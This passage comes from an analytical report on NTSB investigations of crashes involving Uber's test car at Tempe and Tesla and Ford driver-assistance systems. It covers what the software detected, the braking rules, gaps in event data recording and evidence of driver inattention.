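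The NTSB concluded from this that other carmakers probably under-report. Level 2 systems are common outside Tesla. In a study of nine carmakers whose vehicles make up 80 percent of the US passenger fleet, 54 percent of their 2023 models had lane centring, which together with adaptive cruise control makes a Level 2 system. The Board accepted that differences between the systems might explain some of the gap, but not all of it. It also noted that Ford's two main telematics programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed, so Ford could not use them to identify the crashes it had to report.

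The argument is strong, and the two Ford crashes support it, since Ford learned of both by chance. But the figures do not show how many crashes are missing. A car may have lane centring that its driver does not use, and some drivers may use Autopilot far more than others use comparable systems. The figures also do not show that Teslas crash more often, because nobody can calculate crash rates from them without knowing how many miles people drive with each system on.

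To close the gap, the Board recommended in March 2026 (Recommendation H-26-2) that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that the order covers.

### Nine years of asking for automation data

The Board first asked for standard automation data in its September 2017 Williston report. In Recommendation H-17-37, it asked the Department of Transportation to define the data investigators need to understand automated controls in a crash, including which controls were active and when. In H-17-39, it asked NHTSA to use that definition as a benchmark for new vehicles and to make the data readily available to Board and NHTSA investigators. In H-17-40, it asked NHTSA to set a standard reporting format and to require manufacturers to report crashes, incidents and the miles driven with the systems on.

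NHTSA had seemed to agree with the idea. Its 2016 policy on automated vehicles, which dealt mainly with Levels 3 to 5, described better event data recorders as useful for reconstructing crashes. But H-17-39 depended on a definition that the department never produced, and in 2020 the Board classified all three recommendations as "Open—Unacceptable Response".

In 2022 NHTSA proposed changes to the EDR rule, and the Board urged it to add automation data, but NHTSA did not. The final rule, published in December 2024, lengthened the required recording before a crash from 5 to 20 seconds and raised the sampling rate from 2 to 10 times a second. This will give investigators a longer and finer record of speed, braking and steering, but the record will not show whether the driver or the software was responsible for any of it. The government's regulatory agenda for autumn 2024 listed a first step towards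 adding data on partial automation, but NHTSA dropped it in 2025.

Carmakers already record such data in the European Union. Since July 2022, EU rules have required EDRs in new car models to store the status of all safety and accident-avoidance systems, and since July 2024 the requirement has covered all new cars. The rules cover adaptive cruise control and automatic lane steering, which together make up a Level 2 system, though they do not mention partial automation by name. The Board called the US agencies' inaction "alarming" in comparison.

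In its March 2026 report on the Ford crashes, the Board closed all three recommendations as "Unacceptable Action/Superseded". Their main replacement, H-26-3, is simpler because it does not wait for the department to define anything. It asks NHTSA to amend the EDR rule so that every new car with a Level 2 system records, at a minimum:

- whether the system was available;
- whether it was on, or had refused to turn on;
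- the alerts it gave the driver;
- any faults in the automation, the driver monitoring and the collision-avoidance systems.

The EDR rule already provides for commercially available retrieval tools, so if NHTSA adopted H-26-3, a police officer could probably find out whether BlueCruise or Autopilot was on without calling the manufacturer. But the minimum list does not include what the sensors detected or any images of the road, so investigators would still depend on the manufacturer's own module for the evidence that was missing in San Antonio. The Board also dropped its request for miles driven, and none of the 2026 recommendations to NHTSA replaces it.

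NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA in a letter of 14 April 2026 to respond within 90 days, a deadline that passed in mid-July. A search of news coverage found no reply, although NHTSA may have replied without announcing it.

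## What Uber's software perceived before the Tempe crash

Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, and its sensors tracked her until the impact. But the car did not start slowing down for her until the last fifth of a second, and it may not have slowed for her at all.

### From sensors to steering

All of Uber's Volvo XC90 test cars ran the same software at the time, a platform called Krypton. It could drive only on routes that Uber had mapped by driving a car along them manually and recording the lane markings, kerbs, signals and buildings. The software used the mapped route as a starting point to plan the car's path and speed, then kept changing the plan based on what the sensors detected.

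NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual report on the software, sets out the steps between detecting an object and reacting to it:

1. One lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras scanned all round the car. The lidar had a range of over 100 metres, and the radars reached up to 180 metres in a narrow beam.
2. The software fused the data from these sensors, giving some of them priority over others and favouring recent observations. It calculated each object's speed and heading and classified it as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown.
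3. It gave the object a goal that was typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane, and so did a bicycle.
4. It predicted several possible paths for the object from this goal and from its tracking history, meaning its earlier positions.
5. If a predicted path crossed the car's own, the software changed the motion plan, normally by slowing or steering gently.
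6. If gentle changes could not prevent a collision, a separate emergency rule applied.

Most vehicles follow their lane, so assigning them that goal let the software predict where one would go after detecting it only briefly. But the software chose the goal based on the object's label, so an object with the wrong label also got the wrong goal.

### The timeline

Ensar Becic, an NTSB investigator, led the group that examined the software. Its other members were the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. The investigators used sensor playback from Uber to list every change in how the software classified Herzberg or in the path it predicted for her.

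NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which warned that its contents might need correcting, gave the time at which the software recognised an emergency as 1.3 seconds before impact. The final report changed this to 1.2 seconds. The table below summarises the final report's version, and each label and prediction applies until the next row.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
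|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | None yet | None yet | Began speeding up for a higher speed limit |
| 5.8 | 44.1 | None yet | None yet | Reached 44 mph |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Carried on |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | Carried on |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | Carried on |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left | Carried on |
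| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternated between vehicle and other (lidar) | Alternated between static and along the left lane | Carried on |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | Carried on |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane | Carried on |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's path | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | Recognised an emergency and withheld braking |
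| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the car's own lane, fully in its path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | None given | None given | Operator took the steering wheel, which switched the software off |
| 0.7 after | 37 | None given | None given | Operator braked |

When the radar first detected Herzberg, she was about 350 feet ahead of the car and about 10 feet from the central reservation, where the road widens for two left-turn lanes. The radar estimated her speed, but when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object with no history and no known speed. Every later label in the table came from the lidar.

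At 3.9 seconds before impact, the pedestrian had just entered the left through lane, next to the car's lane, and the car was about 243 feet from the point where it would hit her. The software had labelled her a vehicle, so it predicted that she would travel along the left lane in the same direction as the car, when she was actually walking across it. Over the next second or so, her label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other". Each time the label changed, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label held for a moment, the software again predicted that she would move along the lane. It did not predict a collision in either case.

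At 2.6 seconds before impact, the software changed Herzberg's label to "bicycle" and again discarded the record of her movement. At 1.5 seconds, when she was less than 30 metres away and partly in the car's lane, it changed the label back to "other" and discarded the record once more, so it predicted that she would stay still. It planned to pass her on the right. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have steered the car towards where she was heading, and could have worked only if she had stopped.

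At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software again classified her as a bicycle. She was now fully in the car's path, and there was no longer room to steer around her. Even then, the software predicted that she would travel along the car's lane rather than cross the road, and it detected the danger because she was already in the car's path.

The table shows the car slowing by about 4 mph between 2.5 and 0.2 seconds before impact. The software had planned this slowdown 3.6 seconds before impact for a right turn at the next junction, not in response to the pedestrian.

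### How the rules made unstable labels dangerous

TTNews (2019) reported that Robert Sumwalt, the Board's chairman, told the meeting on the crash that the system had "waffled" between the labels. These changes mattered more because each time an object's label changed, the software ignored its tracking history in making the next prediction. The software therefore repeatedly lost the best evidence that Herzberg was crossing the road.

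The software assigned no goal to objects classified as "other", because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object would go, and treated their current position as fixed. It counted such an object as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path. This makes sense for a box lying at the roadside, but not for an unidentified object that has been moving towards the car's lane for several seconds.

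Even so, keeping the tracking history might not have been enough on its own. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software consistently classified her as a bicycle, so it could build up a history again. Yet for that whole second it predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal it assigned based on that label apparently outweighed a second of evidence that she was moving sideways. The NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many more factors than its table lists, so the log does not prove this. But it suggests that the software relied too heavily on what bicycles usually do, as well as discarding too much tracking history.

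The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, because Uber had not programmed crossing the road there as something a pedestrian might intend to do. Uber's training for operators covered jaywalking, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The software could still predict that a pedestrian would cross between junctions, but only from measured speed and direction, and only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian.

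News coverage emphasized this rule. *Uber self-driving car in fatal crash did not recognize that pedestrians jaywalk* (McCausland, 2019) quoted a docket document, according to which the system could not classify an object as a pedestrian "unless that object was near a crosswalk". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeated the claim. But the factual report on the software describes how the system handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, which suggests that it could classify people there as pedestrians. In its analysis, the NTSB accepted that the system could detect and identify pedestrians, and faulted it for not assigning them jaywalking as a goal.

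The pedestrian rule never applied in this crash because the software never labeled Herzberg a pedestrian. Adding a jaywalking goal for pedestrians would therefore not have changed any of the predictions in the table. The rule would have been a problem only if the software had classified her correctly, and even then a stable label would have given it some chance of predicting her path from her movement.

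### The second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could prevent a collision only by exceeding a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). Jerk is the rate at which deceleration builds up, and passengers feel high jerk as a jolt. The deceleration limit equals 0.71 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. The car could brake harder than that, averaging 0.92 g in police tests on the same road.

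When the software detected an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, a period called action suppression. During that second it checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it was worried about false alarms, in which the software would detect a nonexistent hazard and make an extreme manoeuvre. Sudden braking is itself dangerous, since a driver behind may not be able to stop in time.

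After the one-second delay, the software checked whether it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. If it could not, it sounded an alert for the operator and started slowing the car gradually. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

These rules left very little room for emergency braking. By definition, an emergency needed more braking than the limits allowed, and the one-second delay brought the car closer to the hazard, by about 60 feet at Tempe. The software could therefore brake hard after the delay only if the hazard had eased, for example because a pedestrian had moved out of the way or the software had relabelled the object and predicted a different path. When a person really was in front of the car and stayed there, the design left the operator to handle the emergency.

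The operator got no alert when action suppression began. IEEE Spectrum reported that she did, but according to the NTSB's factual and final reports, the alert came only 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to avoid the collision. She had been looking down until about a second before the crash, and she took the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert. According to the NTSB's earlier preliminary report, emergency braking was "not enabled" under computer control and the system was not designed to alert the operator at all. The later reports are more exact, but the difference did not affect the outcome of this crash.

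The jerk limit was also partly to blame. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up from zero to 7 m/s², and the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Even without action suppression, the car would have been unlikely to reach its maximum permitted deceleration before hitting her, though it would have hit her at a lower speed.

The Board accepted that briefly delaying a planned manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system under development, which is bound to make errors. It objected to combining the delay with not braking for a crash that the car could no longer avoid. This distinction is fair because the risk of a false alarm justifies checking before braking, but not holding back once the software has checked and the person is still there.

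Uber's software switched off several Volvo features, including an automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists and might have intervened. Uber and Volvo considered it incompatible with Uber's software because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems tried to brake.

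### How far investigators examined the classifier

Investigators traced in detail how the software's rules led from its labels to the lack of braking, but they did not establish why it produced those labels. The NTSB lists each change of label in its factual report, and attributes the absence of a "pedestrian" label to Herzberg crossing where there was no crosswalk. The Board repeated this explanation in the factual part of its final report. But a rule about which goals to give pedestrians does not explain why the software failed to recognise one, let alone why it switched between "vehicle" and "other".

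The Board's analysis called identifying objects "a challenging task for any ADS" and did not explain further. *NTSB Report implies serious fault for Uber in fatality*, an outside commentary on the preliminary report, noted that software commonly labels an object "unknown" when it first detects it far away. That could explain the "other" label at 5.2 seconds but hardly the one at 1.5 seconds, when she was close. The classifier may have mislabeled her because a person pushing a bicycle looks like neither an ordinary pedestrian nor a cyclist. This is a guess, and neither report contains a test of it.

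The timeline attributes no label to the cameras, so it does not show what, if anything, the software detected in their images. The cameras were one of the three sources that the software used for classification, and the factual report lists detecting pedestrians among the forward camera's main purposes. They may have contributed little before the last two seconds, when the pedestrian appears on the video, but she was in view when the label went back to "other" 1.5 seconds before impact.

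A classifier of this kind usually learns from examples, so its developers do not write a rule for recognising a pedestrian that an investigator could read and criticise. The final report mentions machine learning as part of developing automated driving systems, but neither report describes how Uber trained its classifier. To examine it, investigators could have asked what examples of people pushing bicycles it had learned from and how confident it was in each label. They could also have had Uber rerun the original software on altered versions of the recorded data, for instance with the bicycle removed. Neither report describes such questions or tests. Investigators examined the classifier's outputs and the rules that acted on them.

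This was largely enough for the Board's purposes. The Board concluded that Uber should have expected its software to misclassify people and added safeguards for when it did. That conclusion holds whatever caused the errors at Tempe. An explanation of the labels would also have helped only with this version of the software, but other developers could learn from the rules, because any system that predicts movement from labels needs a way to cope when the labels are wrong.

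The investigation did not establish how unusual these errors were. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and operators regularly met people crossing between junctions. Uber's logs from those trips could presumably have shown whether the software usually recognised such people or kept changing their labels, as it did before the crash. If it often changed them, Uber had a warning long before the crash, but neither report includes this comparison. Regulators had no standard test either, and Sumwalt acknowledged in his draft Senate testimony how difficult it would be to develop a "vision test" for automated driving systems.

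Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software, a version from six months after the crash. It reported that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. This suggests that the sensors had collected enough information to identify her and that the fault lay in how the software used it. But Uber ran the test itself, the new version included many changes besides those to the classifier, and the engineers had had six months to learn from the crash.

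### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed on 20 December 2018. By then the company had changed each of the rules that had failed. The software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and used them with the label to predict its path. It could also predict that a pedestrian would cross the road away from a crosswalk.

Uber removed action suppression in stages, first shortening it to less than a second and testing the effect, then dropping it altogether. The software could now brake in an emergency even if braking would only reduce the force of the impact. Uber also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time needed to reach a deceleration of 7 m/s² from 1.4 seconds to about a third of a second.

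After the crash, Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber moved its own radars to a different frequency, and the two companies worked out when each system should have priority if both commanded the brakes. Radar interference and conflicting brake commands had been real reasons for switching off Volvo's system, but the companies solved both problems within nine months once they tried.

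According to the NTSB's factual report, Uber had planned some of these technical and operational changes before the crash, though the report does not identify which ones. Others came from the company's internal and external reviews, and from safety problems that investigators raised during the inquiry.

Uber told investigators that removing action suppression had not increased false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. This weakens Uber's original reason for using it, but the test conditions had also changed. Before the crash, Uber had tested in Tempe at up to 45 mph. When it reported these results, its cars were driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car needs far less distance to stop and its software has more time to check what is ahead.

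## What production driver-assistance systems detected: Williston, Mountain View and Philadelphia

Investigators could trace how Uber's software changed its classification of what it detected. The production cars that crashed at Williston, Mountain View and Philadelphia mostly recorded what their systems did, such as the speed they held and the steering they applied, and very little about what their sensors detected. Investigators filled the gaps with the manufacturers' descriptions of their designs, track tests and inference.

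### Williston: a trailer across the road

The Tesla that hit the trailer in May 2016 used a forward camera and a radar to detect vehicles ahead. Its forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking were both on, but neither activated, even though the afternoon was clear and nothing blocked the view.

According to the log, the adaptive cruise control detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, so it was apparently working, but it detected none in the last 95 seconds. For that period, the log contained no warning, no braking event and no entry for any object in the car's path. Investigators could therefore tell that the software never registered the trailer, but not why.

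NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2017), which closed the regulator's own inquiry into these systems, explains that the car was designed to brake by itself only if the camera and the radar agreed. The camera relied on a Mobileye chip that classified targets using a large set of images of the rear of vehicles. The side of a trailer was not a valid target in that set. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the lorry was crossing the car's path.

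According to NTSB's Williston report, when the cruise control was on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. This feature seems to have been meant for objects like a trailer blocking the road. The Board concluded that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". That explains why the car did not recognise a vehicle better than it explains why the car did not react to an obstacle.

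The Board's report gives no separate readings from the two sensors, so it does not establish whether the camera missed the trailer, the radar missed it, or both picked up something that the software rejected. NHTSA (2018) listed the data that Tesla supplied to the agency's crash investigators, and the only item about the car's surroundings was the presence and distance of a vehicle ahead.

NHTSA tested part of the design explanation itself. On a test track, a Tesla Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end collisions with a dummy vehicle, but neither responded effectively when the dummy crossed its path or turned left in front of it. NHTSA also asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed its automatic braking for crossing traffic in models up to 2016. One reason, according to a 2011 report from a research project sponsored by NHTSA, is that a crossing vehicle is in the sensors'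 view so briefly that the system usually recognises it very late or not at all. This reason fits Williston poorly, since NHTSA calculated that the driver could have seen the lorry for at least seven seconds. The tests are good evidence that cars of this kind did not brake for crossing traffic, but they do not show which part of the system failed at Williston.

### Mountain View: following the wrong lines

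Walter Huang's Tesla was in the second lane from the left on US Highway 101. The leftmost lane was an exit to another highway. Where the two lanes part, their painted edges open into a paved triangle called a gore, which ended at a concrete barrier with a crash attenuator, a cushion that was already damaged, in front of it. Wagman (2020), in *Tesla crash*, reported the sequence that the Board took from the car's log:

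| Seconds before impact | Distance to the attenuator | What the log recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 6 | Not given | Autopilot on, cruise speed set to 75 mph, following a vehicle about 83 feet ahead |
| 5.9 | 560 feet | Autopilot steered left, towards the gore, with no hands detected on the wheel |
| About 5 | Not given | Autopilot lost the lines of its own lane |
| 3.9 | 375 feet | No vehicle detected ahead; the car began to speed up from 61.9 mph |
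| 3.5 | Not given | Autopilot tracked a line on the right with high confidence; the car was nearly centred in the gore |
| 0 | 0 | Impact at 70.8 mph, with no warning and no automatic braking |

In the last four seconds, Autopilot kept the car between the gore's two solid lines, each eight inches wide, as if they marked a lane. The cruise control no longer detected a vehicle to follow, presumably because the Tesla had left that vehicle's lane, so it accelerated the car to return to its set speed. The car gained almost 9 mph before hitting the barrier. The Board's preliminary report, quoted in Engadget's *Tesla involved in fatal crash sped up before hitting road barrier* (2018), had put the first steering movement at seven seconds before impact but gave the same order of events.

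Staff told the Board's meeting in February 2020 that they could not pinpoint why the car steered left. They thought the cause was probably a combination of faded lane lines, bright sunshine affecting the cameras and the vehicle ahead. According to the log, Autopilot was still tracking both lane lines when it began to steer and lost them about a second later. Losing the lines therefore cannot have started the turn, although Autopilot may already have been tracking them badly.

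According to Fox Business' *Tesla driver in fatal crash had reported problems before with 'Autopilot' feature*, data from the car showed that Autopilot had steered towards the same area on earlier trips and that Huang had corrected it. An error that recurs at one spot is more likely to come from the road markings or layout than from the sun or a particular vehicle ahead. The Board's statement of probable cause attributed the steering to "system limitations" without specifying a mechanism.

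*Fatal Tesla crash highlights risk of partial automation*, from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes a similar crash in September 2017, when a Model S on Autopilot hit a lane divider in Hayward, California. NHTSA investigated another, in which a Honda hit an attenuator at the mouth of an exit ramp, where the right-hand lane line had curved away. The Honda's crash-avoidance systems were on but issued no warning. The car had not crossed a painted line, so a system that warns drivers when they cross one would have had nothing to react to.

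The log also does not show why the Tesla gave no collision warning. The attenuator was stationary and looked nothing like the back of a car, and Tesla's later software changes suggest that this mattered. In 2018 the company added a feature that warns the driver and brakes when the camera detects an unknown object up to 2.5 seconds ahead in the car's path, even without confirmation from the radar. Another update improved the recognition of faded lane markings. Tesla evidently saw room for improvement in both areas, but this does not prove that either weakness caused the crash.

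### Philadelphia: a stopped car at 0.4 seconds

The Ford in Philadelphia recorded more detection data than either Tesla, though only for the last two seconds. Its software fused the camera and radar data and gave the result a confidence level from 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The table shows what the fused system recorded at each approximate distance from the stopped Hyundai, calculated from the Ford's speed.

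| Seconds before impact | Distance to the stopped Hyundai (feet) | Vehicle ahead, as recorded | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 209 | Moving, 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.8 | 188 | Moving, 233 feet ahead and 16 feet to the right | 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 167 to 63 | None | 0 |
| 0.4 | 42 | Stationary, 49 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0.2 | 21 | Stationary, 26 feet ahead | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | Stationary; collision warning requested since the previous reading | 0 |

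The moving vehicle was probably the Hyundai Genesis that had just swerved round the stopped cars, because its recorded position was in the next lane, slightly beyond them.

A separate entry for the camera shows that it detected no threat at any point. The system's checks for a blocked lens and similar faults were normal, and the image the camera saved one second before impact shows a car in the lane about 100 feet ahead and what looks like a person standing beside it. Investigators could make this out in a tiny saved copy, and the software presumably had a sharper image. The camera therefore captured the stopped car, and the failure lay in how the software interpreted the image.

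NTSB inferred that the radar had detected the car at 0.4 seconds, since the camera had not, and that the software did not trigger emergency braking on a radar signal alone. This is plausible, but it does not explain the warning. Ford's collision warning can rely on radar alone when the object is moving, but the system had recorded this one as stationary. The module did not record what prompted the request. Even if the driver got the warning, it came too late to help her.

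Investigators could not use the confidence level to judge how close the system came to braking. The level was 0 for the stopped car, but also for the Genesis, which the system was tracking, and for the second or so when the system recorded no vehicle.

The entries for "no vehicle" are also ambiguous. Ford's system tracks several objects at once, but the module saves data only on the one the system treats as the vehicle ahead in the same lane. The Board wrote that, two seconds before impact, the system had not yet detected the stationary car. The data show only that the software had not selected it as the vehicle ahead. The system may have been tracking the car and ruled it out.

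### Why carmakers discount stationary objects

Radar measures how fast something is approaching, so it is good at picking out moving traffic. But a stopped car approaches at the speed the driver is travelling, and so does every sign, bridge and barrier along the road. If the software treated all of these as hazards, the car would keep braking unnecessarily. Uber delayed emergency braking at Tempe because of the same worry.

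The problem grows with speed because the car has to identify hazards from further away. Ford told the NTSB that the chance of selecting the wrong target is greater at long range, and that it designs its software to balance missed hazards against unnecessary braking. Its adaptive cruise control therefore does not slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph. Ford defines a stationary vehicle as one that the sensors have never registered as moving. This includes a broken-down car that the system first detects at rest, but not a car that brakes to a halt while the system is tracking it.

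Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control was designed not to respond to stopped cars. Both Fords were travelling at more than 70 mph, so they would not have slowed even if their sensors had detected the stopped cars perfectly. BlueCruise still allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Ford says drivers must watch the road at all times. But the owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit, and a driver who had seen the car slow for stopped traffic at lower speeds could easily have expected it to do the same on a motorway.

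That left the emergency systems, which the rule does not affect. According to the manual, they could detect moving and stationary vehicles at speeds up to the car's maximum, but might work less well in some conditions, such as at night. Ford told investigators that it did not expect any current system combining radar and camera to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like those of the two crashes.

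The NTSB reviewed the tests that safety organisations were using when Ford built the cars, but did not test this claim on a track itself. The US government's rating programme tested automatic braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph and collision warnings at no more than 45 mph. Its European counterpart tested at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in these tests, but they did not show what it would do at 70 mph, and the ratings gave carmakers little incentive to solve the problem at that speed.

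From September 2029, a new federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at speeds of up to 62 mph, and at least to begin braking at up to about 90 mph, in the dark as well as by day. NHTSA based the higher test speeds partly on its own 2020 research, which it said showed they were practicable. This suggests that the limits Ford described depend partly on the choice of sensors and thresholds.

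### Decisions without the evidence behind them

A car may fail to brake because its sensors returned nothing useful, because the software classified a real signal as roadside clutter, or because the camera and radar data conflicted. Engineers would fix these faults differently, with better sensors, more varied training images or a lower threshold for braking. A log that records only whether the car requested braking doesn't show which fault occurred.

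In the San Antonio crash, the BlueCruise module saved no data, but the airbag module recorded that automatic braking was switched on but that the car never requested it. The Board took this to mean that the system had not detected a hazard. It could equally mean that the system had detected the stopped Honda with a confidence of 4 when braking required a 5.

Uber could replay the sensor data from Tempe through a later version of its software to see whether it recognised Elaine Herzberg. Nobody could do this for Williston, where the car kept no images of the crash, or for Philadelphia, where it kept one small image a second and no raw radar data. Investigators could still test on a track how a similar car usually responds to a given obstacle, as NHTSA did after Williston. But they could not recreate the Philadelphia crash on a track without knowing when the Genesis swerved and revealed the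 stopped cars.

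## Establishing what the driver was doing

If the software misses a hazard, the outcome depends on whether the person in the driver's seat is watching the road. No instrument measures attention directly, so investigators infer it from the person's hands, phone and eyes.

### Hands on the wheel

The Tesla that crashed at Williston used steering-wheel torque, the turning force from the driver's hands, to gauge whether the driver was engaged. According to the NTSB's Williston report, the weight of the hands was enough to register. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and in that time the car detected the driver's hands seven times, for a total of 25 seconds.

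Above 45 mph, the car waited one to five minutes after it stopped detecting the driver's hands before it displayed "Hold Steering Wheel". If he didn't respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder chime, then gave a final message and slowed to a stop. On this trip it displayed the first message seven times and sounded the first chime six times, but never reached the louder one. The driver touched the wheel as many times as the message appeared, so he probably touched it mainly to stop the warnings. Each touch restarted the sequence, and he could repeat this indefinitely.

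These figures show that he drove almost entirely without his hands on the wheel, but not where he was looking. The Board called steering-wheel torque a "poor surrogate" for engagement because driving is mainly a visual task. Torque sensing counts a driver as engaged if he reads a phone with a hand on the wheel, but not if he watches the road with his hands in his lap. Drivers can also cheat the sensor, and the IIHS now tests whether a weight hung on the wheel will fool a car that requires hands on it.

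The Board still concluded that the Williston driver was inattentive, because he did not react to a lorry that he had several seconds to see. It could not determine why he was inattentive. Investigators examined his phone, two laptops and other devices and found no sign that he was using any of them, but damage made the results for the phone and one laptop inconclusive. His phone records showed no calls or texts near the time of the crash. His sister reported a text from him at 4:03 p.m., about eight minutes into the trip, but investigators could not match it to any device.

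### Phone and app records

At Mountain View, the car's log also showed no hands on the wheel, but investigators had evidence from the driver's phone as well. NTSB's later report on the Ford crashes describes Walter Huang as playing a game on his phone while Autopilot was on, and calls this a clear example of intentional misuse. A game needs someone to play it, so it is better evidence of distraction than music or a podcast. But a game running during the drive does not prove that he was looking at it when the car left its lane. The Board considered the phone evidence together with the lack of hands on the wheel and his failure to steer or brake, and described the distraction as likely.

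Phone companies' records are of limited use because they list calls and texts but not app use. The Philadelphia driver's records showed a five-second call at 3:07 a.m., nine minutes before the crash, and no call or text at the moment of impact. The Board never obtained her phone, and the state police could not download its data, so nobody could check whether she was using an app.

In San Antonio, the records for the driver's main phone showed no calls or texts in the three hours before the crash. Police body-camera footage showed that he had a second phone with an internet-calling number owned by Google. The Board sent Google several subpoena requests but had received no data by the time it published its report.

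At Tempe, police got records from the companies that ran the streaming apps on the operator's phone, which let investigators see her app use. According to NTSB's Tempe report, her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58, after 39 minutes on public roads, so the stream covered the whole drive. With a continuous 43-minute stream, a small difference between the companies' clocks and the car's would hardly matter. The records prove that the show was playing, but she could have been listening without watching.

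### Video from inside the car

Uber's inward-facing camera recorded where the operator was looking. About 15 minutes before the drive, it filmed her taking a phone out of a backpack and placing it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the camera's view. Investigators found a slot there that could have held a phone where she could easily see it.

They then analysed her glances for the whole time the car was on public roads. She looked down towards the bottom of the console for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, or 34 percent of that time. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. It came on her first lap of the route, about 23 and a half minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of road.

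In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the driver looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. She began her last glance down 6 seconds before impact, just before the car's radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, and looked up about 1 second before impact.

The operator, however, told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and her work phone on the passenger seat, and that she had been using the test tablet just before the crash. The video contradicts what she said about her personal phone. The tablet's log shows that she last used the tablet more than 19 minutes before the crash, when the software disengaged and she took over, tagged the event and switched the software back on. After that, the tablet displayed nothing that needed a response.

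The log records only touches, so it cannot rule out that she sometimes glanced at the map on the tablet. But the video shows her looking lower, to where she had put the phone. Uber supplied both the video and the log, and it had an interest in an explanation centred on its employee rather than its software. The streaming records, however, came from other companies and fit the video. Although the camera never showed the phone's screen, the combined evidence that she was watching it is strong.

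Uber had installed the camera partly to check on its operators, but it rarely reviewed the recordings. The Board counted this among the company's failures of supervision.

### Cameras that judge the driver's gaze

Ford's driver-monitoring software uses a camera to estimate which part of the car the driver is looking at, and counts the driver as attentive only when that is the windscreen. BlueCruise gives an alert after five continuous seconds of looking elsewhere. At the time of the crashes, looking at the road for 0.2 seconds restarted the five-second count.

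In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central touchscreen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the touchscreen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the touchscreen for 1.0 and the road for the last 0.2. He looked at the road for one second in total. One passage in NTSB's report gives the total as 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of his longest single look at the road.

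None of his looks at the touchscreen lasted longer than two seconds, the maximum NHTSA recommends for a single glance at an in-car device. Each look at the road also restarted Ford's count. The system therefore classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert in those five seconds.

The Board used laboratory research to judge whether such short looks could have been enough. In a study it cites by Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), people who saw brief clips of driving missed 57 percent of sudden, obvious hazards when only 1 percent of the clips contained one. Other researchers had found that people could spot hazards in clips of under half a second when half of the clips contained one. Hazards are rare for a driver on a nearly empty motorway at night, as they were in the first study. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers who had looked away for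 more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard. This driver's last look at the road began 0.2 seconds before impact, so he had no time to respond to anything he saw.

He received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact, each after looking away for five or possibly eight seconds. The Board added these periods to the four seconds he looked away at the end and concluded that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The total is right, but it covers about the last 34 to 37 seconds, because most of the time he spent looking away before the first alert fell more than 30 seconds before impact.

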